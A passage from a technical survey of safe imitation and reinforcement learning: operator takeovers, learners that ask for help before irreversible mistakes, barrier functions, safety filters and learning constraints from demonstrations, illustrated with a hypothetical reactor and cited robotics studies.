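Reinforcement learning can also make a policy faster than its demonstrations. In *SpeedAug*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on demonstrations that they had sped up by random amounts. The policy then practised with a reward for finishing the task, which was worth more the sooner the policy finished. After 16 minutes of practice on a real robot that put blocks in a box, the policy achieved 20.8 successes per minute, compared with 11.4 for a policy trained at the original speed, and needed no more resets per success. A person supervised the practice, marking each success and stopping the robot when it did something dangerous.

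Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SPEEDTUNING*, kept a cloned policy's movements and trained a second policy to choose their speed. The robot moved more than 2.4 times as fast overall, slowing down for delicate steps such as pouring almonds, but its success rate on real tasks was slightly lower. They note that cutting a piece of tape and sticking it to a box takes over 15 seconds by remote control but under 5 seconds by hand.

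Both studies compared the robots' speed with that of cloned policies, but did not time human operators on the same tasks. If a cloned policy works at the same speed as its operator, the robots that outpaced the cloned policies were also faster than their operators, but a direct trial would be needed to confirm this.

### Late, missed and needless takeovers

All these methods depend on when the operator takes over. Liu and colleagues give a bound that shows the trade-off. Suppose the operator takes over only when the learner's action would cost more than p points. Let ε be the learner's error rate on the data from takeovers. Adjusted for the reactor's maximum of 0.5 points per step, the bound is

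J(operator) − J(learner) ≤ pH + 0.5 × H²ε × (share of steps with takeovers).

With p = 0.01, an ε of 0.1% and takeovers on 5% of steps, the reactor learner loses at most 2 + 1 = 3 points. The 2 points are the most it can lose through mistakes that the operator lets pass. This limit rises to 10 points if the operator misses mistakes that each lose up to 0.05 points.

Needless takeovers increase the second term. If the operator controls every step, the data contain only the operator's own states, and the bound returns to 20 points, the same as for behaviour cloning. The same trade-off applies to programs that decide when to hand over control. SafeDAgger gives the operator control when it predicts that the learner's action will differ too much from the operator's. LazyDAgger uses a lower threshold for returning control to the learner than for taking it away, which prevents rapid switching.

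*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates a region around the operator's usual runs and hands control to the operator when the machine gets too close to the edge. The method turns into behaviour cloning if the region is too narrow, while the learner stops improving too early and ends up worse if it is too wide.

In RLIF, needless takeovers also penalise good actions. A 5% chance of a needless takeover at each step means about ten in a 200-step start-up. If they are equally likely after any good action, they add noise without changing which policy is best. But a nervous operator who takes over whenever the reactor heats quickly will teach the learner to heat it slowly, even when fast heating is safe.

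When the operator takes over late, the training data lack the most useful corrections. Luo and colleagues describe a safety driver who brakes just before a collision. HG-DAgger would learn from this driver to brake hard at the last moment, but it would get no labels for the earlier steps that caused the danger. RLIF can learn to avoid the situation, because reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to earlier actions, but this takes more practice. If the takeover comes too late to prevent damage, u is large and DAgger's guarantee is weak.

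If the operator fails to take over when the learner makes a mistake, HG-DAgger gets no correction and RLIF gets no penalty. This is most serious when the operator keeps missing the same mistake, because RLIF then treats it as acceptable. At Texas City, an operator who relied on the faulty level indicator to supervise a learner would have had no reason to take over as the learner kept filling the tower.

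## Can the floor hold when a mistake cannot be undone?

A missed takeover matters most when the learner's mistake destroys the machine, because the learner then has no later round in which to correct it. Most guarantees for learners that practise assume that good performance later can make up for any mistake, or that the machine starts afresh after each run. Without either assumption, the learner needs help before it acts. In the methods below, the learner decides when to ask the operator.

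### Two unmarked valves

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the basic difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner must choose between two untried actions. One leads to high scores forever and the other to low scores forever, and the learner cannot tell in advance which is which.

Suppose a new reactor has two unmarked valves, and the learner has to open one to begin. One valve starts the coolant, and the reactor earns 1 point per step from then on. The other destroys the reactor, which then earns nothing. If the learner opens the left valve with probability q, the reactor survives with probability q if the left valve is the coolant valve, and with probability 1 − q if the right one is. One of these probabilities is at most 50%, so in at least one of the two cases the learner loses, on average, at least half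 of what an informed operator would earn. A longer horizon does not reduce this fraction, because the learner only gets one try.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of machines to show that no learner can do well on both without prior knowledge. An operator who knows the plant can supply that knowledge with a single answer.

### How a wrecked machine can count as a success

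Regret depends on the reference policy and the state that policy starts from. Suppose the learner scores 70 points in each of its first two start-ups, then wrecks the reactor at the beginning of the third. Over 100 start-ups, an operator who averages 70 points would have earned 7,000. The learner earned 140, so its regret is 6,860.

Many analyses instead start the reference policy from whatever state the learner has reached. The operator would also score zero with a wrecked reactor, so start-ups 4 to 100 add no regret. Total regret is only 70 points, or 0.7 per start-up, and this average would shrink towards zero over a longer series. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, remark that an agent in a trap is "(finally) acting optimally" by this standard.

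The weaker standard also encourages dangerous behaviour. Cohen and colleagues studied learners guaranteed to become optimal, in this sense, on any machine a computer could simulate. They proved that such a learner eventually causes any given event or loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the learner's destruction, the learner is eventually destroyed or incapacitated. The proof assumes only that the true machine never offers an endless run of nearly perfect scores, since a learner that found one could stop exploring.

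Plaut and colleagues therefore compare two separate runs from the same starting state, one controlled by the learner and one by the operator. A learner that opens the wrong valve then has a regret of almost T, the total number of control steps. A performance floor that covers irreversible mistakes needs this stricter comparison.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), considers only survival. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and the probability of surviving the whole period is the product of these. Over 200 steps, an operator whose actions are each 99.99% safe has a 98% chance of surviving, while a learner whose actions are each 99.9% safe has an 82% chance. The learner never observes these probabilities and learns only from the operator's answers.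 If a plant does not explode, for example, the learner cannot tell how likely an explosion was.

The method works as follows:

1. A prediction algorithm proposes the action that the operator would probably take. It gives less weight to candidate policies that have disagreed with the operator's answers.
2. The learner looks for the nearest state in which it previously asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar and the operator chose the proposed action.
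3. If that state is close enough, the learner takes the action. Otherwise it asks the operator and follows the answer.
4. The learner also asks on a small, random share of steps to improve its predictions.

The guarantee assumes that advice transfers between similar states. If the operator chose an action in one state, taking it in another state changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe, compared with the operator's own choice there, by at most

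L × (distance between the two states).

With L = 0.0001 per kelvin, using advice from a state 5 K away adds at most 0.05 percentage points to the risk on that step. If the prediction algorithm makes 20 mistakes and the learner never uses advice from further away, the total added risk is at most 1 percentage point. The learner needs to measure distances between states but doesn't need to know L. As the period T grows, the method uses a smaller maximum distance, so that the total added risk approaches zero. The share of steps on which the learner asks for help also approaches zero.

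The operator need not be optimal, but the result guarantees only that the learner is nearly as safe as the operator. If the operator has a 5% chance of destroying the plant over the period, the learner's chance may be slightly more than 5%. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no operator is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

### Operators whose policy cannot be learned

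Transfer between similar states is not enough by itself to prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, if the share of steps on which the learner asks a question falls to zero, its worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 100%, even when the operator is perfectly safe.

The construction divides one state variable into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the learner can't use an answer from one section to choose correctly in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, the learner can ask only 1,000 questions, L = 1, and the variable runs from 0 to 1. At least 9,000 sections never get an answer, so the learner has to guess on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about half of them. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but after 450,000 of them the learner's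 chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result requires the operator's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. A policy such as "open the valve above a certain temperature" qualifies, because a few of the operator's answers show roughly where the threshold is. The states must also vary randomly enough that they do not keep landing exactly where the learner is unsure. This randomness is not needed if the class is simple by a stricter measure.

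### The price of many state variables

The 2025 paper extends the result from survival to ordinary scores. As in Ross and Bagnell's argument for behaviour cloning, the regret is at most about T × R, where R is the total probability that the learner's choices divert the machine from the operator's course. But in this case R falls as T grows, because the learner asks for help whenever the situation is unfamiliar.

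For a machine with d state variables, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret and the number of questions are both at most of the order of

T^((2d+1)/(2d+2)).

The average regret per step and the share of steps with questions therefore approach zero, but very slowly when there are many state variables.

| State variables | Steps until the share of questions falls to 10% | Reactor start-ups of 200 steps |
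|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 3 | 100 million | 500,000 |
| 10 | 10²² | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

*Calculated from the bound of Plaut and colleagues, without constants and logarithms.*

The numbers are so large because the learner may need an answer in every region of the state space. Plaut and colleagues suggest that recordings made in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions, but they caution that the method needs perfect distance measurements and a fully observed state. A faulty sensor, such as the level indicator at Texas City, can make a dangerous state look familiar, so the learner would not ask.

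This method never uses the scores, so it has no way to discover that an unusual action works better than the operator's normal one.

### Always safe, sometimes right

Kosoy's learner does use the scores, and it aims for the best policy instead of the operator's. The operator has to meet two conditions in every state:

- The operator never takes an action that permanently reduces the best achievable long-run score.
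- The operator takes a best action with at least some small probability p.

The learner begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the machine responds and how the operator behaves. At regular intervals, it draws one hypothesis according to its current probability and plans the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the operator might take that action. If so, the action must be safe, because the operator never takes a ruinous action. Otherwise, the learner usually hands the step to the operator and watches. After each step, it updates the probabilities and discards hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

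Suppose the reactor has four valve settings. Setting A earns 0.475 points per step, B and C each earn 0.2, and D destroys the reactor. The operator chooses A on 5% of steps, divides the rest equally between B and C, and never chooses D. The operator averages about 43 points over 200 steps. A copy that always takes the operator's most frequent action chooses B or C and earns 40. Kosoy's learner learns from the operator that A is safe and from the scores that A is best, so its total can approach 95.

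This is the clearest condition for learning from someone far from optimal, because it sets no minimum for the operator's average return. If no action can do permanent damage, even an operator who acts at random meets the condition. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier post on the method, compares this with a related setting in which the learner could not observe the scores and the operator had to choose the best action more often than any other, much as the clean-up effect requires.

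If the learner plans over M effective steps, its total regret against the best policy grows like M^(3/4), and the number of steps it hands over to the operator grows like M^(1/4). Planning over 16 times as many steps therefore halves the average regret per step and only doubles the number of handovers. Few handovers are needed because the learner mostly hands over when its hypotheses give different predictions of the operator's action, so observing that action helps narrow them down.

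The proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and one hypothesis must be correct. The worst-case bound grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 1,000 hypotheses, and ignoring other factors, the bound guarantees nothing until M exceeds about 10¹⁸.

The safety condition allows no exceptions. If the operator chose D once in 10,000 steps, the learner could wrongly conclude that D was safe and choose it too. The next section discusses operators who breach limits.

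### Preparing for the worst plausible machine

The learner in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) can consider infinitely many models of the machine, including models whose behaviour depends on the whole history. It does not need a finite list of states. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β, such as 95%, then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models.

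To decide whether to ask, the learner draws one model of the machine and one of the operator from its current beliefs. It hands over control if the operator's predicted return exceeds its own worst-case return by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case return is zero.

If the true machine and the operator's policy are among the models, the learner eventually does at least as well as the operator, and the probability of a handover approaches zero. The learner can also do better than the operator. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the operator tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 point and one that earns half a point, for an average of 0.75. In the long run, the learner chooses the 1-point action more than half the time, so it averages more than 0.75.

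This result compares the learner with an operator who starts from the learner's current state, the weaker comparison that a wrecked reactor can pass. A separate theorem has to deal with the wreck. Take any event that a sufficiently simple computation can recognise from the history of actions and measurements. The probability that the learner is ever the first to cause it is at most

(1 − β) / w.

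Here w is the initial probability of one model, in which the machine behaves exactly as it really does until the event happens, and every score after that is zero. No evidence can distinguish this model from the truth before the event happens. If β is high enough, the learner keeps considering this model, so causing the event has a worst-case return of zero. The learner therefore picks another action or asks the operator, without engineers ever having to describe the event.

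But they do have to choose β. If w is one in a million, limiting the risk to 5% requires a β of 99.999995%. In a forum post about the paper, Cohen concedes that a learner pessimistic enough to be safe might never do much better than a person (michaelcohen, 2020). Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, adds in a comment that such a learner may always defer to the operator and so be useless.

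Cohen and Hutter offer two replies. If the operator controls the machine for a long period first, the learner starts with much more confidence in the true model, which raises w. They also argue informally that people often miss patterns that an observer with the same evidence could be 99% sure of, so a learner with a β of 99% could still outperform them. Such a learner would not have the safety guarantee calculated above.

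### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026) gets a similar effect with a simpler method. The real scores lie between 0 and 1, but the learner treats a score of −L as possible, for some large L. Once it has been getting good scores consistently, it expects any gain from trying something new to be small compared with the possible loss.

At each step, the learner predicts the weighted average of its future scores under the best policy it can find. Then one of three things happens:

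- If the prediction is −1 or lower, an operator controls this step.
- Otherwise, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, a randomly chosen operator takes over for a while. These periods show the learner strategies it might not have tried, and they slowly become longer.
- In all other cases, the learner follows its own policy.

With L = 1,000, a 0.2% chance that every future score will be −1,000 is enough to trigger the first rule. The average number of steps that trigger this rule over the machine's whole life is at most about 276,000 if γ is 0.95 and the learner initially gives the true machine a probability of one in a million.

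The random takeovers continue forever but become rarer. With the same γ, each takeover lasts about 46 steps by the millionth step, and the operators still control the machine about a third of the time. At one step per minute, reaching that point takes almost two years. By the billionth step, the operators' share is about 6%.

For any small ε, the expected number of steps on which the learner's prospects are at least ε worse than the best operator's grows more slowly than

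T^(2/3+ε).

With 1,000 times as many steps, the number of poor steps grows roughly 100-fold, so their share falls to about a tenth of what it was. The best operator can vary with the situation. Cohen and Hutter's paper covered only one operator and gave no rate of improvement. But both results start the comparison from the learner's current state.

The safety theorem covers any event that a computer program can recognise from the history. If K is the length in bits of the shortest such program, and

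L ≥ 2^(K + C)

for a fixed constant C, the learner never causes the event before an operator does. The learner considers every computable machine and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. A machine that works normally until the event and then scores −L forever has a description only about K bits longer than one that works normally throughout. If L is large enough, even this small probability makes the event too risky.

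A larger L also protects against occasional slips by an operator. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, the learner will not cause the event until it has happened at least 36 times. This helps when the event is a near miss, but not when it is an explosion, because even one is unacceptable.

### What the proofs cost

A large L makes the performance guarantee weak. The underlying bound includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), but the quantity it limits can never exceed T. With L = 1,000, the bound guarantees nothing until T reaches about 2 × 10²⁰ steps. An event that takes 50 bits to describe requires an L of at least 10¹⁵, even if C is zero. Each extra bit doubles L and multiplies the number of steps needed by about 64.

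No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs learner exactly, because it would have to consider every possible program. Ebtekar and Cohen note that limiting the events to those a computer can recognise quickly would give a computable but still very slow version. They hope that neural networks, which also seem to favour simple explanations, could approximate the method. The theorem would no longer apply to an approximation, so its safety would need separate evidence.

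A related learner, Cohen, Catt and Hutter's Mentee, has a little experimental support. It leaves exploration to an operator and defers to the operator more often when the expected information gain is higher. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak operator, it outperformed both the operator and several learners that explored on their own.

Caution also rules out harmless novelty. The Golden Handcuffs learner cannot distinguish a faster heating curve that no operator has ever used from an explosion, because both are unprecedented. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest adding more capable or adventurous operators, including programs, if engineers can verify that they are safe. Kosoy's second condition imposes a similar limit, because an operator who never takes the best action cannot show that the action is safe.

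### Slow and fallible operators

When the learner asks for help, the operator only has to know a safe action. An operator who supervises practice also has to recognise every dangerous action in time. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person who never causes a certain kind of failure may still not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to it.

But all four methods assume that the operator answers before the machine has to act again, and their proofs don't cover delays. If the reactor needs an action every minute and the operator takes five minutes to understand the situation, several steps pass without help. The learner could ask earlier, or wait in a safe holding state if the machine has one. A reactor may be able to idle, but a car on a motorway cannot simply stop in its lane.

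An operator who responds promptly may also face an unfamiliar situation. Suppose an operator has never overheated a reactor because they always heat it slowly. If the learner heats it faster and then hands over, the operator has to control a reactor hotter than any they have dealt with. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their guarantee requires operators to remain safe even after other policies have acted.

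Operators' habits can also weaken the protection. A learner that avoided only unprecedented events could still have overfilled the tower at Texas City, because the operators there routinely overfilled it.

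## How can the learner be safe when the operator is not?

A learner that copies its operators also breaks the limits they break. The reactor's operator exceeds the temperature limit in 2% of start-ups, so a perfect copy would exceed it about as often, while meeting the performance floor exactly.

How to keep the learner safe depends on whether engineers can write the safety limit down. A maximum temperature or a minimum distance between two aircraft is easy to state, and engineers can check any action against it, whatever the operator did. It is harder to define how close a robot may bring a knife to someone's arm. The learner has to infer such a limit from people's behavior or demonstrations, which works badly if those people break the limit themselves.

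### Discarding the unsafe runs

The simplest remedy, deleting the runs that broke the limit and cloning the rest, can leave the learner almost as unsafe as the operator. Suppose the operator opens the coolant valve late in 20% of start-ups, and one in ten late openings leads to a breach. Deleting the runs with breaches leaves 98 of every 100 start-ups, 18 of which include a late opening. A controller cloned from these runs opens the valve late in 18.4% of start-ups and breaches the limit in 1.8%, compared with 2% for the operator.

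*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) describes a more extreme case. The operator is a program that crosses an 8 × 8 grid on which 20% of moves go in a random direction. It enters an unsafe square within 64 steps in 24.6% of runs. Zhou and Li gave a feature-matching learner 10,000 demonstrations that all avoided unsafe squares, yet the learned policy entered one in 82.6% of runs. The demonstrations showed where the goal was, but the learner scored the unsafe squares no lower than their neighbours.

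### Checking each policy against a written limit

Zhou and Li's solution, *counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning*, adds a check to feature matching:

1. The learner computes the best policy for its current feature weights.
2. A *model checker*, a program that calculates probabilities from a model of the machine, works out how likely the policy is to reach an unsafe state.
3. If the probability is within the limit, the policy joins a list of candidates. Otherwise, another program produces a *counterexample*, a set of paths to unsafe states whose combined probability exceeds the limit.
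4. The learner chooses new weights that favour the operator over the candidates and the candidates over the counterexamples. After each failed check, it gives the counterexamples more influence.

The learner finds out what to avoid from the counterexamples, so nobody has to demonstrate an accident. On the grid, with a limit of 5%, the learned policy entered an unsafe square in 4.2% of runs.

The final policy provably meets the limit in the model, and its feature totals are at least as close to the operator's as those of the starting policy. However, the starting policy only has to be safe and might do nothing but stand still, so the method doesn't guarantee a useful minimum level of performance.

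Zhou and Li also tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart. In all 2,000 demonstrations, the pole stayed up for the full 200 steps without breaking the safety rule.

| Policy | Probability of breaking the rule | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matching alone | 49.1% | 165 |
| Limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible policy | 0% | 8 |

*Results from Zhou and Li.*

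The safest policy lets the pole fall. In a third task, a car had to build up momentum to climb out of a valley, and with a limit of 20% it never reached the top in the time allowed. For both of these tasks, Zhou and Li built the model from sampled data, so the calculated probabilities are only as accurate as that model.

### Barrier functions and safety filters

Engineers can also check each action just before it reaches the machine. A *barrier function* h gives every state a number, which is negative in all unsafe states. For a controller that acts in steps, a simple version of the rule is

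h(next state) ≥ (1 − c) × h(current state),

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above and every action obeys the rule, h never becomes negative. Let h be the reactor's distance from its temperature limit, with c = 0.2. At 10 K below the limit, the temperature may rise by at most 2 K in the next step, and at 5 K below, by at most 1 K.

This choice of h fails if the temperature can keep rising after cooling starts. Suppose it is rising by 5 K per step, and full cooling can reduce that rise by only 1 K with each step. Even with full cooling, the temperature will rise by another 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 K, so a reactor 8 K below its limit is already certain to exceed it. A valid barrier function subtracts this unavoidable rise, which gives h = 8 − 10 = −2. To be valid, the function must ensure that at least one available action obeys the rule in every state where h is zero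 or above. For complicated machines, it is hard to find a function that meets this condition without ruling out most of the useful states.

A *safety filter* enforces the rule while the machine runs. It lets the learner's action through if the action obeys the rule, and otherwise substitutes the nearest action that does. If the learner outputs 60% heating and the rule allows at most 45%, the reactor gets 45%. The proof of safety doesn't depend on how the action was chosen, so it holds even if the learner has copied the operator's bad habits. It does require a valid barrier function and a model that predicts the next state accurately.

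Some filters don't need a formula for h. They accept an action only if a backup policy, such as braking, could keep the machine within its limits afterwards. Learning model predictive control provides similar protection by allowing only plans that end in known safe states.

### Using the filter during training

If a policy often proposes unsafe actions, its filter has to intervene often and may take the machine far from the intended behaviour. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, therefore used a filter to train a safer policy. After each ordinary imitation step, their method takes up to eight correction steps, each moving the policy's actions towards the nearest actions the filter would accept. The final policy runs without the filter.

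The test used a simulated race car, with DAgger collecting labels from a program that acted as the operator. An episode counted as a violation if the car strayed too far from the centre of the track or turned more than 90 degrees from the track's direction.

| Controller | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 25.8% | 5.171 s |
| Operator with filter | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Plain imitation | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
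| Imitation of the filtered operator | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Imitation with a safety penalty, at its best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Imitation with correction steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

*Results from Cao and Borrelli. Lap times count only laps completed before a violation.*

The learner with correction steps was faster and safer than its operator. Imitating the filtered operator was not enough for safety, even though every label was safe, because the learner still made its own mistakes.

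In theory, the policy's actions in the training states approach safe ones if each correction step consistently moves them in the right direction. This condition did not hold in the racing test. Only 6–7.5% of the states used for the correction steps needed a correction, but 88–95% of the resulting squared change in the policy's actions occurred in states that needed none.

Instead, the early corrections helped by changing where the car drove, and therefore which states the operator labelled. When Cao and Borrelli trained new policies by plain imitation, 3.6% of episodes had violations if the data came from runs with correction steps, compared with 30.6% if it came from plain imitation runs. Even where the theory applies, it covers only the training states, and Cao and Borrelli still recommend a filter as a fallback.

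### Learning a barrier function from safe runs

If nobody can write the limit down, engineers can treat the region that operators have used safely as the safe region. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do this with a proof of safety. The proof assumes that the machine's equations of motion are exact and that every demonstration is safe.

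The method treats states close to a recorded one as safe and a thin layer around them as unsafe. A computer can pick points in that layer, so nobody has to visit it. The method then looks for a smooth function that is positive well inside the recorded region and negative in the layer. In each recorded state, the operator's action must also satisfy the barrier rule with some margin.

The margin lets the proof cover the gaps between recorded states. If the margin is 0.1 and can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance, the rule holds up to 0.05 away from each recorded state. Ignoring constants, covering three state variables that each run from 0 to 1 takes about 20³ = 8,000 recorded states, and covering ten takes about 10¹³. Operators normally use only a small part of that space, so fewer states are needed. The demonstrations should also show how to move away from danger, but a careful operator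 may seldom need to.

In one test, people used a web page to steer two simulated aircraft past each other. Robey and colleagues learned a barrier function from these runs, then started the aircraft facing each other from various positions. The aircraft avoided a collision every time, though their ordinary controller alone would have made them collide. The researchers report checking all the conditions of their theorem only for a simpler machine with two state variables.

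*Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SECURE, a similar method designed for people without robotics training. While the robot stands still, users move an arm around it to show which distances feel too close, and tilt its cup to show how much tilt is too much. These near-dangerous states surround the dangerous ones, so a robot that never enters them cannot reach the dangerous states.

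Twelve participants demonstrated how to serve coffee and then reached for books while the robot served it. Policies and barrier functions were trained either on each participant's own data or on everyone's. Average safety ratings ranged from 31.3 to 35.4 out of 42 and were highest for a policy trained on everyone's data with a barrier function trained on the participant's own data, but the differences were not statistically significant. One participant said of a shared barrier function that "it felt like the robot was aiming the coffee cup to my face". Every robot in the study used a barrier function, so the ratings do not show how much it helped.

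The researchers also had a robot cut food next to a person's arm. The knife touched the arm in all ten trials under two methods without a barrier function, and in none under SECURE. Ten trials are too few to show that such accidents are rare under SECURE, a problem discussed in the next section.

SECURE assumes that every state in the task demonstrations is safe, so it would accept the temperatures that the reactor's operator reached in the 2% of start-ups that went over the limit. The learned function can also mistake unsafe states for safe ones, and it accepted 4.1% of unsafe states in a simulated test where the researchers knew which states were unsafe. Yang and colleagues describe the method's safety assurances as empirical, not absolute.

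### Safe operators with different goals

Some limits apply to a total over a whole run, averaged across runs, instead of to single states. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) infers such limits from several operators who all stay within them but pursue different goals. The method, CoCoRL, assumes that each limit applies to a weighted sum of known features whose weights are unknown.

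Suppose the day operator averages 8 minutes above the warning temperature and 20 tonnes of coolant per start-up, while the night operator averages 2 minutes and 60 tonnes. If both are safe, any policy that averages 5 minutes and 40 tonnes is also safe, because its weighted sum is halfway between theirs for any weights. The same reasoning applies to any policy whose figures are a weighted average of safe operators' figures. The learner can search these policies for the one that best serves a new goal.

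CoCoRL rejects a policy that averages 2 minutes and 20 tonnes, even though it might look better than either operator's, because an unknown limit could forbid that combination. Lindner and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no set of policies larger than the one CoCoRL accepts is guaranteed to be safe.

This guarantee requires the operators to be safe but not skilled. If they all behave alike, though, the set shrinks to policies with the same totals as theirs. If they perform optimally for sufficiently varied goals, the learner's regret against the best safe policy eventually reaches zero. The operators' totals are estimated from recorded runs, and halving the amount by which the learner might exceed a limit takes four times as many runs.

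Inverse reinforcement learning can produce an unsafe policy even when the operator is optimal. Suppose a fast policy earns 90 points and spends 10 minutes above the warning temperature, and a slow one earns 60 points and spends none. With an average limit of 5 minutes, the best choice is to use each policy in half of the start-ups. An inferred reward function can make this mix optimal only if it scores both policies equally. But then using the fast policy every time is also optimal, and that averages 10 minutes, twice the limit. Lindner and colleagues proved that in some tasks, every reward function that explains the operator's behaviour also makes an unsafe policy optimal.

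CoCoRL's guarantee covers only averages. A policy that averages 5 minutes above the warning temperature per start-up could spend 50 minutes above it in one start-up out of ten and none in the others. The reactor's operator counts as safe if the limit allows a breach in 2% of start-ups, but not if it allows a breach in only 1%.

### Failed and rejected runs

Failed runs contain information about danger, but most of a failed run may have been harmless. Prabhakar and Billard (2021), in *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, ask people only whether a whole run failed and, if not, how safe it was. Their method searches for a barrier function that is negative throughout the failed runs, but allows exceptions where successful runs passed through the same states. In a preliminary simulation, it located an obstacle using runs that had stopped when they hit it. Prabhakar and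 Billard left formal guarantees for future work.

This approach is weak when people accept dangerous habits as normal. At Texas City, it would have treated the routine overfilling as acceptable and flagged only the extreme level reached on the day of the accident.

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) combines a small set of rejected runs with a large set of high-scoring runs, some of them unsafe. It trains a cost model to assign higher total costs to the rejected runs, much as T-REX learns from rankings. The learner then imitates the large set, with a penalty for actions with a high predicted cost. On six simulated tasks, OSIL was generally safer than the competing methods and earned similar rewards. Its performance worsened as the number of rejected runs fell from 50 to 5.

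OSIL also has a performance bound, relative to the policy that produced the large set:

J(learner) ≥ J(recorded policy) − 2ε / (1 − γ) × √D.

Here ε is the most that any single action can change the learner's expected score, and D measures how far the two policies differ in the state where they differ most. D is infinite if the learner never takes an action that the recorded policy sometimes took, so the bound is useless for a learner that has completely stopped taking an unsafe action. Burnwal and colleagues support the method's safety only with experiments.

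Operators who are both safe and fast may be hard to find. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets of runs, one safe but possibly slow and the other fast but possibly unsafe. The learner imitates the fast operators as closely as it can, using only combinations of state and action that the safe operators also used. A policy that meets this condition exactly is proven to avoid the unsafe region with high probability, but a trained network only approximates such a policy. The two sets must also overlap, because the learner cannot take a fast route that the safe operators never took.

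Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, tested the SafeQIL method on human demonstrations. The learner is given the task's scores but not its constraints. The method penalises states unlike the demonstrated ones because they may be unsafe, and discourages the learner from valuing actions there more highly than actions in a similar demonstrated state. People used a keyboard to demonstrate each of four simulated driving and navigation tasks 40 times, without violating any constraints.

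| Task | Human reward | SafeQIL reward | SafeQIL safety cost | Safety cost when ignoring limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 11.4 | 5.3 | 34 | 49 |
| Circling inside boundaries | 24.3 | 27.1 | 29 | 392 |
| Pressing buttons | 14.1 | −3.8 | 70 | 299 |
| Pushing an object | 7.5 | −0.6 | 57 | 245 |

*Average results from Papadopoulos and Vouros. The human safety cost was zero in every task.*

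SafeQIL was much safer than a learner that ignored the limits, but less safe than the people it learned from. It also got less reward than they did in three of the four tasks, so perfectly safe demonstrations were not enough to guarantee either safety or the performance floor.

### When a filter breaks the floor

A filter can make a learner safe but reduce its return below the operator's. In Cao and Borrelli's test, the filter removed all the operator's violations but made laps about 0.9% slower.

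The loss can be much larger. Suppose the reactor's operator heats fast in half of start-ups, averaging 80 points and breaching the limit in 4% of those. In the other half, the operator heats slowly, averaging 60 points with no breaches. This gives the usual average of 70 points and a 2% breach rate. Engineers add a filter, but their model is imprecise, so they include a wide margin that rules out fast heating. A perfect copy of the operator now heats slowly every time and averages 60 points, 10 short of the floor it met without the filter.

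A proof of the floor therefore has to cover the learner and filter together, and the performance difference lemma offers one way to do this. Suppose the filter changes an average of six actions per start-up, and each change lowers the operator's expected score by at most 0.4 points. If the learner otherwise matches the operator, the combination averages at least 70 − 2.4 = 67.6 points, which meets a floor with a slack of 3. Engineers must count the changes with the filter switched on, because the filter alters which states the reactor reaches. The learner must also match the operator in those states, some of which may be missing from the records.

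Each proof may also allow a small chance of failure. If the floor and the safety guarantee each hold with probability at least 97.5%, both hold with probability at least 95%.

Sometimes no safe policy can match the operator's score, because the operator earned part of it by breaking the safety limit. The performance guarantee then has to be based on a lower benchmark, such as the shielded operator's score that Galesloot and colleagues use.

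Filters can also raise the return when unsafe actions ruin the task. In a simulated test by Yang and colleagues, a robot arm had to push a tall block without knocking it over. SECURE succeeded in 96.6% of trials, compared with 52.9% for the same type of learner without the barrier function.

Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) built a filter, described in *To Do or Not to Do*, that keeps a camera-guided robot where the goal is visible and its policy can recognise it. The filter needs no detailed model of the robot's motion, and in one test on a real robot it raised the success rate from 60% to 87%. But it protects only task success, and a robot can hurt someone while completing its task.

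### When no demonstration is safe

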